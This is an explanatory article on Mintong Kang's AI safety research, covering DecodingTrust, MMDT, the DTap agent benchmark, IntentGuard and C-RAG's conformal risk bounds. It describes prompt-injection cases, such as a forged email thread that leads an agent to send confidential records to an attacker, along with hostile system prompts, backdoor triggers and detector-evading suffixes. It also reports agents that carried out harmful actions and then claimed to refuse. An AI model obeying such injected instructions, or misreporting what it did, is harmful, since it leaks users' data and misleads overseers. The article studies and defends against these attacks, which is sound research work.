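# Mintong Kang's research on testing language models and certifying their risks

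## Who Mintong Kang is and the ideas his work uses

Mintong Kang is a computer scientist who works on the safety and security of AI systems, especially large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of his papers look for inputs that make a model misbehave, while others try to prove a limit on how often, or how badly, a model can go wrong. In June 2026, his homepage listed him as a doctoral candidate at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and a student researcher at Google DeepMind, after internships at NVIDIA Research and Amazon AWS AI. His views are available only in his papers and on that page, which lists his aims as automatic "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults), robust guardrails and certifiable safety guarantees.

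His adviser is Bo Li, whom the University of Illinois' profile *Bo Li* lists as an associate professor in the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science. In *Taking the Time to Implement Trust in AI*, Seidlitz (2023) reports Li's view that researchers cannot call a system trustworthy against every possible attack. They must state a threat model, meaning what the attacker knows and can change, before they can offer a guarantee. Seidlitz also credits Kang and a fellow student, Jiawei Zhang, with building a scalable version of the group's "learning-reasoning" framework, which adds human reasoning to a trained model so that it can become more robust without losing accuracy.

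The bibliographic entry for Mintong Kang lists at least 23 papers from 2021 to 2025. The earliest are about medical images and about models that learn new categories from a few examples. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) began the work on safety. It sets an upper limit on a trained model's average error on any fair population within a set statistical distance of the training data. A population is fair if each outcome is equally common in every group, for instance every age group. If the training data are so skewed that no fair population lies that close, there is no certificate. Tests and attacks followed in 2023 with DecodingTrust, a broad test of OpenAI's GPT models, and DiffAttack, an attack on defences that use an image-generating model to clean up tampered inputs. The main papers of 2024 offer statistical guarantees.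 One of them, C-RAG, puts an upper limit on the errors of models that look up documents. Since 2025 most of the work has been on guardrails, such as the rule-based R2-Guard, and on agents, which are language models that can act through tools like a browser or an email account.

People outside his specialty know Kang mainly for DecodingTrust. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and Kang was one of its six joint first authors. Nearly all his publications are joint work, so the claims in those papers belong to all their coauthors.

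### Models, attacks and guardrails

A language model continues a passage of text one word or part of a word at a time, using probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. What it learned may be out of date or wrong, and its answer will read just as smoothly. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common remedy. A program searches an outside collection for documents or worked examples relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers.

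An adversarial input is designed to make a model fail. The simplest kind is a prompt that coaxes a chatbot into writing something harmful. Agents are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read while working. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on which Kang was a core contributor, describes one such case. The attacker plants a forged email thread in which the user seems to approve a data transfer. The agent reads the thread, infers consent and sends confidential records to the attacker.

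A guardrail is a separate model or program that checks what passes between a language model and the outside world. *SafeMCP* (2026) expresses the usual design for agents as a formula in which the agent picks an action and the guardrail compares it with a safety policy. The guardrail then either lets the action through unchanged or replaces it with a refusal, which halts the task. Guardrails for chatbots check input or output text in much the same way.

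A guardrail can miss something dangerous or block something harmless, and the rate of one error means little without the other. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) measured both for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. On a curated set of violations, it caught 85% and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. On injected instructions from AgentDojo, a test suite for agents, it caught only 54% and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless cases. The paper's explanation is that Llama Guard's categories describe harmful content and apply only partly to violations of an agent's policy. For example, an instruction to forward an email can violate that policy without containing any harmful language.

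Kang's own answer to hidden instructions dates from his NVIDIA internship. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, start from the observation that text which looks like an instruction does no harm if the model ignores it. A professor's email about how to submit homework is full of instructions, and a detector that flags them all would be a nuisance. Their system, IntentGuard, therefore works on what the model is about to do:

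- It makes the model begin its reasoning with a list of the instructions it intends to follow, and revise the list at the end.
- It traces each listed instruction back to the part of the input that it came from.
- If that part is untrusted, such as a web page, it either asks the user to confirm or masks the passage and runs the model again.

The tests used attackers who knew how the defence worked. In one scenario on Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, the defence cut the success rate of attacks from 100% to 8.5%. That is a large improvement, but it was measured against particular attack methods, and the defence depends on the model listing its intentions faithfully.

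### Scores, attacks and certificates

A benchmark score is an average over a chosen set of tests. It is the easiest kind of evidence to collect and to compare across models. The score applies only to those tests and similar ones, and the two Llama Guard results show how much it can change when the tests change. A model with a high average can still give a disastrous answer to a question the benchmark didn't include.

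A single successful attack proves that a failure exists, however well the agent does on average. Chen and colleagues made their examples hard to dispute by building working copies of more than 50 kinds of environment, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and checking the state of the simulated system after each attempt. An attack that moved money, for example, counted as a success whatever the agent wrote about it, since some agents carried out the harmful action and then refused. A good share of the attacks succeeded against every agent they tested. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the most resistant, but attacks on it still succeeded about 25% of the time. Attacks on agents built with Google's development kit succeeded 55.7% of the time when a third party hid the instructions.

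These percentages are also benchmark scores and need to be interpreted with the same care. The team developed the attacks against a stand-in agent and kept the effective ones. So the rates do not measure how often an ordinary user should expect trouble, and an attacker who tuned the attack to one product might well succeed more often.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, as *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) shows. The paper tests a detector that labels text as harmful or safe. Adding the words "do not answer this question" to a harmful request can flip the label to safe, so an attacker who may add 20 word-pieces should succeed. Yet when the researchers protected the detector with a defence that relies on randomness and ran a strong automated attack of that length, the system still appeared more than 60% robust. The randomness had disrupted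 the attacker's search, but the weakness may have remained.

Certificates are meant to close this gap by setting a mathematical limit on failure that holds for every case their assumptions cover, including cases nobody has tried. For example, Harvard D3's *Certifying LLM Safety Against Adversarial Prompting* describes a method called erase-and-check, which can defend against an attacker who disguises a harmful request by adding up to 20 word-pieces to the end. The defence removes the last piece and runs a safety filter on what remains, then removes the next and checks again, up to 20 times. One of these checks covers the original request alone, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, no disguise of up to 20 pieces can get through. The guarantee doesn't cover longer disguises or harmful requests that the filter would have missed anyway. Harmless prompts also go through the filter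 many times, which gives it more chances to block one by mistake.

The 2022 fairness certificate from Kang and colleagues also depends on its assumptions. It puts an upper bound on the model's error for every fair population within a chosen distance, but it doesn't cover populations further away. The main question about any certificate is therefore whether its assumptions fit the setting where people will use the system.

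### Conformal prediction: a worked example

Most of the certificates in Kang's later work are statistical and rely on conformal methods, which use a model's errors on known cases to give a guarantee about new ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the common version, which needs a calibration set of examples with known answers that were not used in training. The model has had no chance to memorise these examples, so its errors on them are a fair indication of its errors on new cases.

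Take a model that names the animal in a photograph, and 99 calibration photographs with correct labels. Each photograph gets a score that is high when the model is badly wrong. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label, so a fox squirrel that the model called a fox squirrel with probability 0.8 scores 0.2. Now sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off is the score in position

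k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where n is the number of calibration scores, α is the error rate one is willing to accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a 90% target, α is 0.1 and k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The cut-off is the 90th smallest score.

If that score is 0.7, the model returns every label it gives a probability of at least 0.3 for a new photograph. The list will include the true label at least 90% of the time.

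The proof is mostly counting. The new photograph's score, which nobody can compute yet, has some rank when placed among the other 99. If all 100 photographs come from the same source in no particular order, every rank is equally likely. The new score falls at or below the cut-off when it ranks among the lowest 90, and the chance of that is 90 in 100. Ties can only raise that chance. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the model's lists of labels will then be too long to be useful.

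The formula also shows the limits of a small calibration set. With 99 scores, a target of 99.5% requires the 100th smallest, which does not exist, so the method can only meet the target by listing every possible label. Safety researchers often care about rare, severe failures, and for one that happens once in ten thousand cases, the method needs at least 9,999 calibration examples to be useful.

The 90% is an average over cases. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) points out that the success rate may be better than the target on easy cases and much worse on hard ones. If one photograph in ten is blurred, a method could succeed on all the clear ones, fail on all the blurred ones and still meet its 90% target exactly. The same paper cites a proof that, in general, no method can guarantee the rate for each individual input.

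The 90% figure is also an average over possible calibration sets. An unlucky draw of 99 photographs can give a lower rate, and the rate typically varies by about three percentage points either side of 90%. For this reason, some later methods, including C-RAG, attach a confidence level to their limit.

The phrase "from the same source in no particular order" describes exchangeability, the one assumption the argument requires. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) defines a set of random cases as exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but calibration questions from last year and user questions from this year may not be, because people start to ask about different things. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift.

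A small shift need not ruin the guarantee. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a limit on how far the success rate can drop below its target. Roughly, the limit depends on how much swapping the new case with each calibration case in turn changes the probabilities of the resulting errors. If the swaps make almost no difference, the guarantee barely weakens. In practice, nobody knows the size of the change beforehand, so one usually has to assume or estimate it.

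Attackers are a harder problem than drift. They choose inputs because the model fails on them, so those inputs do not come from the calibration source. A 90% rate on ordinary questions therefore gives no information about the rate under attack. A certificate that covers attacks has to define what the attacker may do, as erase-and-check does by limiting the length of the disguise.

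## DecodingTrust: testing GPT models on eight kinds of trustworthiness

In early 2023 people were already proposing to use GPT models in healthcare and finance, but most safety tests covered only one weakness at a time. In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight separate properties, such as toxicity, privacy and fairness, which they called "trustworthiness perspectives". OpenAI kept changing its models, so the team used fixed versions, released on 1 March 2023 for GPT-3.5 and 14 March for GPT-4. Both versions are now several generations old, so the results are historical.

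DecodingTrust tests GPT models under both standard and hostile conditions. Many of the hostile conditions put a misleading instruction in the user's message, the system prompt (where a developer sets the model's role and tone), or both. Others reword a question or add misleading worked examples for the model to imitate.

The paper's author note lists Kang among the lead authors but does not say who led which perspective.

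The table gives the overall scores for the two GPT models and for Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Perspective | What a good score requires | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Avoiding abusive text | 47 | 41 | 80 |
| Stereotype bias | Rejecting stereotyped statements | 87 | 77 | 98 |
| Adversarial robustness | Coping with text altered to mislead | 57 | 64 | 51 |
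| Out-of-distribution robustness | Coping with unusual styles and unfamiliar events | 74 | 88 | 76 |
| Adversarial demonstrations | Resisting misleading worked examples | 81 | 78 | 56 |
| Privacy | Keeping personal details back | 70 | 66 | 97 |
| Machine ethics | Recognising immoral acts | 86 | 77 | 41 |
| Fairness | Treating groups alike in predictions | 78 | 64 | 100 |

No model scores best in every category. Each score also averages several quite different experiments, so it can hide large differences between their results, as the toxicity and fairness tests show.

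### Toxicity

The main toxicity test uses RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 unfinished passages for a model to continue. The team took 1,200 passages labeled in the collection as especially likely to draw out toxic text, and 1,200 harmless ones. The model generated 25 continuations of each. Perspective API, an online classifier for abusive language, scored every continuation from 0 to 1.

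The "toxicity probability" is the share of passages for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more. This makes it much higher than the share of toxic continuations. If each continuation had an independent 1.5% chance of being toxic, the probability of at least one in 25 would be

1 − (1 − 0.015)²⁵ ≈ 0.31, or 31%.

Under ordinary instructions, the toxicity probability on the toxic passages was 32% for GPT-3.5 and 31% for GPT-4. Their later training on instructions and human feedback clearly helped, since the largest version of GPT-3, an older model without it, scored 100%. On harmless passages, the newer models scored about 1% or less, compared with 31% for GPT-3.

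A hostile instruction to ignore OpenAI's content policy and prefer offensive language undid nearly all of that. The team put it in both the system prompt and the user's message. The toxicity probability rose to 98% for GPT-3.5 and 100% for GPT-4 on toxic passages, and to 99% and 100% on harmless ones.

These models produced offensive text because someone asked for it, so the figures are weak evidence of what an ordinary user would have seen. They matter more to a business that builds a product on the model and assumes that the model's training will stop an abusive customer. They are also too close to 100% to rank the two models. The average score of the worst continuation for each passage separates the models a little better, at 0.86 for GPT-3.5 and 0.94 for GPT-4 on the toxic passages.

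The team then tried 33 hostile system prompts. Blunt demands for offensive language worked better on average than elaborate role-play, and the three most effective prompts were plain instructions to add swear words.

In another experiment, the team used GPT-4 to write new passages that were more toxic than the originals, expecting a harder test. Under ordinary instructions, the toxicity probability instead fell to 13% for GPT-3.5 and 19% for GPT-4. The team suspects that the models refused to continue the most blatant passages.

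### Fairness

For fairness, the team turned to Adult, a standard dataset of personal records, and asked the models to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The main measure is the demographic parity difference:

| P(model predicts high income, given male) − P(model predicts high income, given female) |

Suppose a model predicts a high income for 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The difference between the two rates is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. A difference of 0 means that the model predicts a high income equally often for men and women.

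Base rate parity applies the same subtraction to the true answers in a dataset, without taking the absolute value. The name is confusing, since a high value means less parity. It is 0 if half the men and half the women in the data have high incomes, and 1 if all the men and none of the women do.

The experiment put 32 worked examples in the prompt and varied how unbalanced they were. The 200 test cases stayed balanced, so any change in the results came from the examples.

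| Base rate parity of the examples | GPT-3.5 difference | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4 difference | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (balanced) | 0.033 | 61.5% | 0.10 | 72.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.026 | 69.5% | 0.11 | 78.5% |
| 1 (fully unbalanced) | 0.12 | 70.5% | 0.28 | 79.0% |

Both models became more accurate but less fair between the first row and the last, so someone who chose examples by accuracy alone would have picked the most skewed set. A second measure, which compares men and women whose true incomes fall in the same bracket, also worsened, from 0.12 to 0.34 for GPT-4.

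The half-unbalanced examples in the middle row brought almost the whole gain in accuracy and barely changed the difference. Most of the rise in the difference came with the last step, which added at most a point of accuracy, so the trade-off the paper describes between accuracy and fairness is uneven. With only 200 test cases, the smaller changes could easily be chance, and the rise for GPT-4 is firmer evidence than the one for GPT-3.5.

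Balanced examples could also reduce unfairness. On a skewed test set, 16 of them cut GPT-4's difference from 0.71 to 0.38, while its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 78%. A model can only reach a difference of 0 on a skewed test set by making mistakes. For example, if 75% of the men and 25% of the women in the set have high incomes, a model that gets every case right has a difference of 0.5.

The overall fairness score has the same problem. Four small open models, including Llama 2, scored a perfect 100. A model that gives everyone the same answer would also score 100, even if its predictions were useless. The authors acknowledge that a higher fairness score also indicates weaker prediction.

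### Was GPT-4 "more vulnerable"?

The study's best-known finding compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy on standard tests but more vulnerable to misleading instructions. In AIhub's *Interview with Bo Li* (2024), Li left out this distinction and listed as her first finding that "GPT-4 is more vulnerable than GPT-3.5". She restored it for a University of Chicago article, which reports that GPT-4 did better in general but that misleading prompts reversed the result.

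The limited version has good support. In the stereotype test, the models had to agree or disagree with 1,152 statements about 24 groups of people. A system prompt that merely permitted offensive answers made little difference. When the prompt told the model to be biased against each statement's group, agreement rose by a further 35 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 54 for GPT-4. GPT-4 also did worse against "backdoors", worked examples that teach a model to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. The trigger worked about 49% of the time on GPT-4 and 22% on GPT-3.5.

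Results on moral judgement were more mixed. The team took 200 descriptions of immoral acts from ETHICS, a set of everyday scenarios with moral labels, and counted how often each model called them acceptable. Without any hostile instruction, the error rate was 6% for GPT-3.5 and 4% for GPT-4. An instruction to treat everything as, in effect, acceptable raised the rate by 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and by 96 for GPT-4, which then got every case wrong. A vaguer instruction to answer in the style of a jailbreak raised it by 27 points for GPT-3.5 and only 10 for GPT-4.

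The team tested the same five instructions on ETHICS and on scenarios from text-based games. GPT-4's errors rose more than GPT-3.5's in seven of the ten comparisons. In one of the other three, telling GPT-4 that it was an immoral assistant cut its error rate on the games from 35% to 16%. It is therefore fair to call GPT-4 "more vulnerable" on average, but the average doesn't reliably predict how a particular attack will affect it.

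It fits even less well when the attack contains no instruction. AdvGLUE is a set of language tasks with small wording changes meant to cause mistakes. GPT-4 answered 78% correctly and GPT-3.5 67%. The team then built harder versions by attacking open models and reusing the attacks that worked. On the most effective set, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 56% and GPT-3.5's to 49%. GPT-4 stayed ahead, though it had lost slightly more of its normal accuracy.

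DecodingTrust attributes this to GPT-4 following instructions more precisely, including bad ones. That would account for the moral-judgement results, since a model that follows instructions closely would be affected more by an instruction that dictates the answer than by a vague one. It also fits one of the privacy tests, in which the team put personal details such as phone numbers and passwords into a conversation, told the model to protect them, and then asked for them. GPT-4 withheld all of them, while GPT-3.5 revealed several. When shown three worked examples of leaking, both models revealed every type of detail.

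The explanation is plausible, but DecodingTrust presents it as a possibility and does not test it separately. The two models also differ in size and training, so a proper test would compare versions of one model that differ mainly in how closely they follow instructions.

Li's unqualified version may partly reflect the overall scores, where GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on six of the eight perspectives. (In the paper's text, GPT-4 has the best result on adversarial demonstrations, but in its table GPT-3.5 is ahead.) Those scores depend on how much weight the hostile tests get. The privacy score is a plain average of three tests, and GPT-4 scored higher only on the one about details in a conversation. Counting that test twice would put GPT-4 ahead on privacy, by about 68 to 66.

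### Reception and criticism

DecodingTrust won its NeurIPS award in the Datasets and Benchmarks track. In their conference talk, Wang and colleagues listed Amazon, Anthropic and two American national laboratories under collaborations and integrations, but didn't say what each had done. The team released its code and ran a public leaderboard.

Some of the study's authors worked at Microsoft, which used GPT models in its products. Microsoft Research's blog post about the study, *DecodingTrust*, reports that the team worked with Microsoft's product groups to confirm that the weaknesses did not affect the company's customer-facing services at the time, partly because finished products add protections around the model. The team also shared the results with OpenAI, which noted the potential weaknesses in its published descriptions of the models. The assurance about Microsoft's services is reasonable,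 but it does not cover developers who used the model directly through OpenAI's programming interface, as the researchers did.

DecodingTrust acknowledges several limits. OpenAI had not published its training data, so the researchers had to guess which inputs would be new to the models. Toxicity, bias, ethics and fairness are partly matters of opinion, and the paper leaves it to later work to examine how well its measures match human judgement. Most of the tests were one or two turns long, whereas real conversations can be much longer.

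Automatic scoring is another weakness, because any bias in Perspective API carries over into the toxicity results. DecodingTrust acknowledges that the API has known flaws and may be biased against some groups, but cites evidence that it generally agrees with human raters.

To test privacy, the team gave the two models names from a public archive of emails by staff of the energy company Enron and asked for the matching addresses. GPT-4 gave the right address up to 48% of the time when it was shown five examples from the same email domain. Neither model reached 1% with examples from other domains. DecodingTrust treats the correct answers as a sign that the models had memorised the archive, and GPT-4 probably had seen it. But anyone who knows a person's name and employer can often guess the address, so the 48% may include many guesses.

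Fixed test sets also become less useful over time, because a developer can train a model on published prompts until it passes. The authors therefore said they would keep newly generated prompts private. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology, counts DecodingTrust among the first broad tests of proprietary models, but says such benchmarks test a model at a single point in time and cannot show how problems change as models improve. The review makes this point partly to recommend its own long-term view, but the criticism is fair, and DecodingTrust had said much the same about its focus on two dated models.

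### Images: MMDT

Two later projects applied the method to new kinds of systems. In *MMDT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models that turn text into images and models that answer questions about images. The tests cover six perspectives: safety, hallucination (making things up), fairness, privacy, adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution robustness. Kang is one of eight lead authors.

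The safety tests hid harmful requests in several ways, such as writing them inside a picture or presenting them as fiction. The researchers recorded how often a request got past the model's refusals and, separately, how often the output was actually harmful. The two rates do not always rise together. When the researchers gave the image generator DALL·E 3 harmful requests directly, 50% got through and 12% produced harmful images. When they disguised the requests as innocent ones, 95% got through but only 11% produced harmful images. Many safety benchmarks count only refusals, so they would have shown a sharp decline in safety.

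Averaged over all the safety scenarios, the image generators' rate of harmful output ranged from 12% for Amazon's Nova Canvas to 31% for Flux. Among models that answer questions about images, it ranged from 1% for GPT-4V to 62% for the open model LLaVa. The newer GPT-4o, at 9%, did worse than GPT-4V. Another model judged which outputs were harmful, so the doubts about automatic scoring apply here too.

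Every model averaged below 50% accuracy on hallucination, but the researchers had picked the questions that three stand-in models found hardest. One of the privacy tests asked models to locate recent street views that the team had collected. GPT-4o named the right country for 98% of them, the right city for 60% and the right ZIP code for 27%. Models rarely declined to try.

MMDT also corrects part of the 2023 fairness test by adding a measure of "overkill fairness", which penalises a model for sacrificing historical or factual accuracy to look fair. Among the models that answer questions about images, those that were less unfair tended to overcorrect more in this way.

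### Agents: DTap

The DecodingTrust-Agent Platform, or DTap, followed in May 2026, with Kang as one of 11 core contributors. Several authors, including Bo Li, list an affiliation with the company Virtue AI. DTap simulates services in 14 areas, such as finance and customer service. Chen and colleagues report that the work took 17 specialists 20 months and more than 16,000 hours.

The benchmark has 6,682 tasks, of which 3,876 are attacks. The rest are harmless jobs that test whether an agent is still useful. An automated attacker devised the attacks by trying a strategy, checking whether it had worked and adjusting it, and people then reviewed the results. The benchmark answers two complaints about the 2023 study, because agents work through many steps and a program checks what they did in the simulated service. But once published, the attacks are again a fixed set.

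The attacker is either the user or a third party who hides instructions for an honest user's agent. The highest success rate, 59.6%, came when malicious users attacked OpenClaw, an agent framework, running on the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hidden instructions worked better in an agent's tools and add-on skills than in the emails or web pages it read, perhaps because agents treat their own tools as more trustworthy.

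Results also varied by type of harm. Agents were fairly good at refusing to write sexual content or help with weapons, but much worse at detecting when a series of ordinary-looking steps would send private data to a stranger. Payment and shopping services were harder to attack than email and calendars.

Agents built on Google's Gemini models resisted malicious users better than they resisted hidden instructions. Chen and colleagues return to the 2023 explanation and suggest that Gemini follows instructions less closely. As in 2023, the team did not test this interpretation directly. Neither of the later projects can show whether newer models would do better on the original DecodingTrust tests, because both used new tasks and new ways of scoring.

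## C-RAG: an upper limit on the errors of models that retrieve documents

DecodingTrust's scores have no margin of error. In *C-RAG*, Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024) used test results to calculate an upper limit on a model's error on new cases from the same source. They designed the method for RAG systems, but it also works for a language model without retrieval.

### From a calibration set to a limit

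The method starts with a fixed configuration of the system, which has three settings:

- how many retrieved examples go into the prompt
- how many answers the model writes
- how similar a new answer may be to earlier ones before the program discards it.

The system then works through a calibration set, and a risk function scores each result from 0 (good) to 1 (bad). The average score is an estimate of the average risk on new cases, but a lucky draw of calibration cases could make it too low. Proposition 1 in the paper adds a margin for luck:

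α̂ = min{ h⁻¹( ln(1/δ)/N ; R̂ ), Φ⁻¹( δ/e ; N, R̂ ) }

Here R̂ is the average risk on the calibration set, N is the number of calibration cases, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, so 90% confidence means δ = 0.1. The result, α̂, is called the conformal generation risk.

Both terms follow from the same reasoning. If the true average risk were b, a calibration average as low as R̂ would become less likely as b increased. The limit is the value of b at which this probability falls to δ. The exact probability depends on the unknown distribution of the risks, so each term is based on an upper bound on that probability.

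The h term overestimates the chance as exp(−N × h(R̂, b)), where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) grows as a and b move apart. The Φ term treats each case as an independent trial that fails with probability b. It multiplies the chance of N × R̂ or fewer failures in N trials by e, about 2.718. Both overestimates are valid, so C-RAG can use whichever gives the lower limit.

With 1,000 calibration cases, an average risk of 0.30 and 90% confidence, ln(1/δ)/N is 0.0023, and h(0.30, b) reaches that value at b = 0.332. For the Φ term, δ/e is 0.037, and the chance of 300 or fewer failures in 1,000 tosses falls to 0.037 when b is 0.327. The limit is the smaller of these two values of b, 0.327. With only 100 calibration cases and the same average risk, it would be about 0.39.

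A developer can also use the calculation in reverse, by setting a target risk and asking which configurations meet it. For each configuration, C-RAG computes an upper bound on the chance of seeing such a low calibration average if the true average were at the target, and accepts the configuration if that bound is small enough. Testing more configurations makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so the method divides δ by the number tested (a Bonferroni correction).

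With 20 configurations and δ = 0.1, for example, the chance for each configuration must be 0.005 or lower. Suppose the target is 0.35 and there are 1,000 calibration cases. A configuration that averages 0.30 has a chance of about 0.001, so it passes. One that averages 0.31 has a chance of about 0.01, so it fails, although it would have passed easily if the developer had tested it alone.

### When new cases differ from the calibration set

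Proposition 1 needs new cases from the same source as the calibration set. Theorem 2 allows a distribution shift of limited size, which it measures by Hellinger distance, a number from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources with nothing in common. The theorem first raises the average risk to

R̂ + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − R̂) + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) × √V + an allowance for sampling error

where ρ is the largest distance allowed and V is the variance of the risk on the calibration set. It then puts the result into the formula for the limit, with δ divided by 8.

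With a distance of 0.1 and a variance of 0.04 in the example above, the two terms for the shift add 0.07 and the sampling allowance adds 0.11, which raises the average from 0.30 to 0.48. The final limit is about 0.52. Much of the rise from 0.327 would occur without any shift, since this version gives about 0.43 even at a distance of 0. This is because the proof must include allowances for several sampling errors at once, and each allowance raises the limit.

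A distance of 0.1 is also quite small. If 20% of the calibration questions are medical and only that share changes, it can rise to about 32% before the distance exceeds 0.1. If users start asking a kind of question that the calibration source never produces, the distance stays within 0.1 only while such questions make up less than about 2% of the total. To keep the distance small, Kang and colleagues recommend choosing or reweighting calibration cases to resemble real use, but they acknowledge that collecting fresh user queries for this could be slow and expensive.

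### An average, not a single answer

Proposition 1 cannot be right as Kang and colleagues state it. They write as if it covered individual outputs, with a probability of at least 90% that an output's risk is no higher than the limit. But if 30% of outputs have a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 0, the average risk is 0.30 and the limit is 0.327, so 30% of outputs exceed the limit.

The proof in the paper's appendix supports a limit on average risk, rather than on the risk of a single test case. It assumes a limit above the expected risk and applies two inequalities about averages. Kang and colleagues restate the result for a single test case only afterwards. The earlier methods they adapted also bound the average. The sound reading is therefore that, for at least 90% of the calibration sets one might draw, the system's average risk on new cases is no higher than the limit. Theorem 2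 needs the same correction, since its proof also starts from average risk.

An average can hide a dangerous minority of cases. If 5% of questions concern drug doses and have an average risk of 0.90, and the other questions average about 0.27, the overall average is still 0.30. *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) makes the same objection to conformal prediction in general.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that outputs with excessive risk can still occur and suggest that more calibration data would largely prevent them. More data would bring the limit closer to the true average but would not change the model's answers.

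### Does retrieval lower the limit?

The paper's Theorem 1 concludes that retrieval probably lowers the limit. Its proof uses a much simplified system:

- The retriever is better than random at telling examples with the same meaning from examples with different meanings, and its scores are fairly stable.
- The language model is a transformer with one layer. (A transformer is the usual design for language models, and real ones have dozens of layers.)
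- Each example, however long, counts as a single token, or word-piece. The output is also one token, and the risk is the share of wrong outputs.
- The collection is large and contains enough examples of every possible answer.

The chance that retrieval fails to lower the limit is then at most the sum of two parts, one for the transformer and one for the retriever. For a very large collection, the retriever's part is 25/(16 × the number of retrieved examples), or about 0.10 for 15 examples and 0.31 for five. For one example it is above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

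The premises also contradict each other. A transformer divides its attention among the examples in its input, and the shares add up to 100%. The theorem requires every relevant example to get more than 2/n of the attention, where n is the number of examples retrieved, and the proof relies on more than half of those examples being relevant. With 15 examples, at least eight would each need over 13% of the attention, which adds up to more than 106%. As written, the theorem does not apply even to a one-layer model. A better proof might repair this, but for now the case that retrieval helps real models depends on experiments. The flaw does not affect Proposition 1, which makes no assumptions about how the model works.

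### What the experiments measured

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B with four retrievers and more than 6 million documents from 30 public datasets. The model's four tasks were to write email subject lines, sentences using a given set of words, descriptions of data records, and descriptions of restaurants. The retrieved items served mainly as worked examples for the model to imitate, so the tests provide little evidence about systems that look up facts.

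The team computed the limits at 90% confidence and compared them with the average risk on randomly drawn test sets. The risk stayed within the limits, and on some test sets it came very close to them. Retrieving more examples generally lowered the limits. The table shows the limits for the email task with three different models.

| Model | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
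| Llama-2-7B | 0.953 | 0.957 | 0.836 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.897 | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.889 | 0.823 | 0.772 |

Retrieving a single example slightly raised the limit for Llama-2-7B, so retrieval does not always help. The limits are also very high for a scale that ends at 1, partly because the risk function is 1 minus ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words an output shares, in the same order, with a reference text. A good subject line can easily use different words from the sender's and so get a high risk score.

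Word overlap is a poor measure of truth. If the reference is "The trial found the drug safe", the output "The trial found the drug unsafe" shares five of its six words and has a risk of only 0.17. "No harmful effects turned up in the study" is much closer in meaning but has a risk of 0.86. Overlap doesn't measure safety either, since a harmful text can match a harmful reference perfectly. C-RAG accepts any risk function between 0 and 1, and Kang and colleagues suggest using one for bias or ethics. The guarantee would then apply to the scores the scoring program gives, even when those scores are wrong.

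To test distribution shifts, the team reweighted existing test cases and found that the limits held and stayed informative up to a distance of about 0.2. Theorem 2 also covers new kinds of questions, which reweighting does not test.

When the model writes several answers, the risk function counts only the best one. Users can't identify that answer because they don't have the reference text. The paper illustrates the problem with the question "Which team won the 2020 World Cup?" The most elaborate configuration produced three answers. In one, the model correctly said that 2020 was not a World Cup year, but in another it blamed the pandemic for the tournament's absence, the same mistake it made without retrieval. The authors count this as a success, but the limit doesn't protect a user who reads only one of the three answers.

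### Attackers and dishonest participants

Two other papers from 2024 extend conformal guarantees to settings with an opponent. Both concern models that return lists of possible labels, as in the animal photograph example.

*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who makes small changes to an image. The attacker may change many pixels, but the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, must stay below a fixed radius. Following the group's learning-reasoning approach, COLEP trains simpler models alongside the main classifier to detect features such as shape and colour, then links them with logical rules such as "a stop sign is an octagon".

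Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a speed-limit sign so that the main classifier gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9, while the shape model correctly sees no octagon. Applying the rule changes the probability to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × eʷ)

where w is the weight of the rule. With the weight of 1.5 that the team used in its experiments, the result is 0.67. The rule weakens the mistake without removing it.

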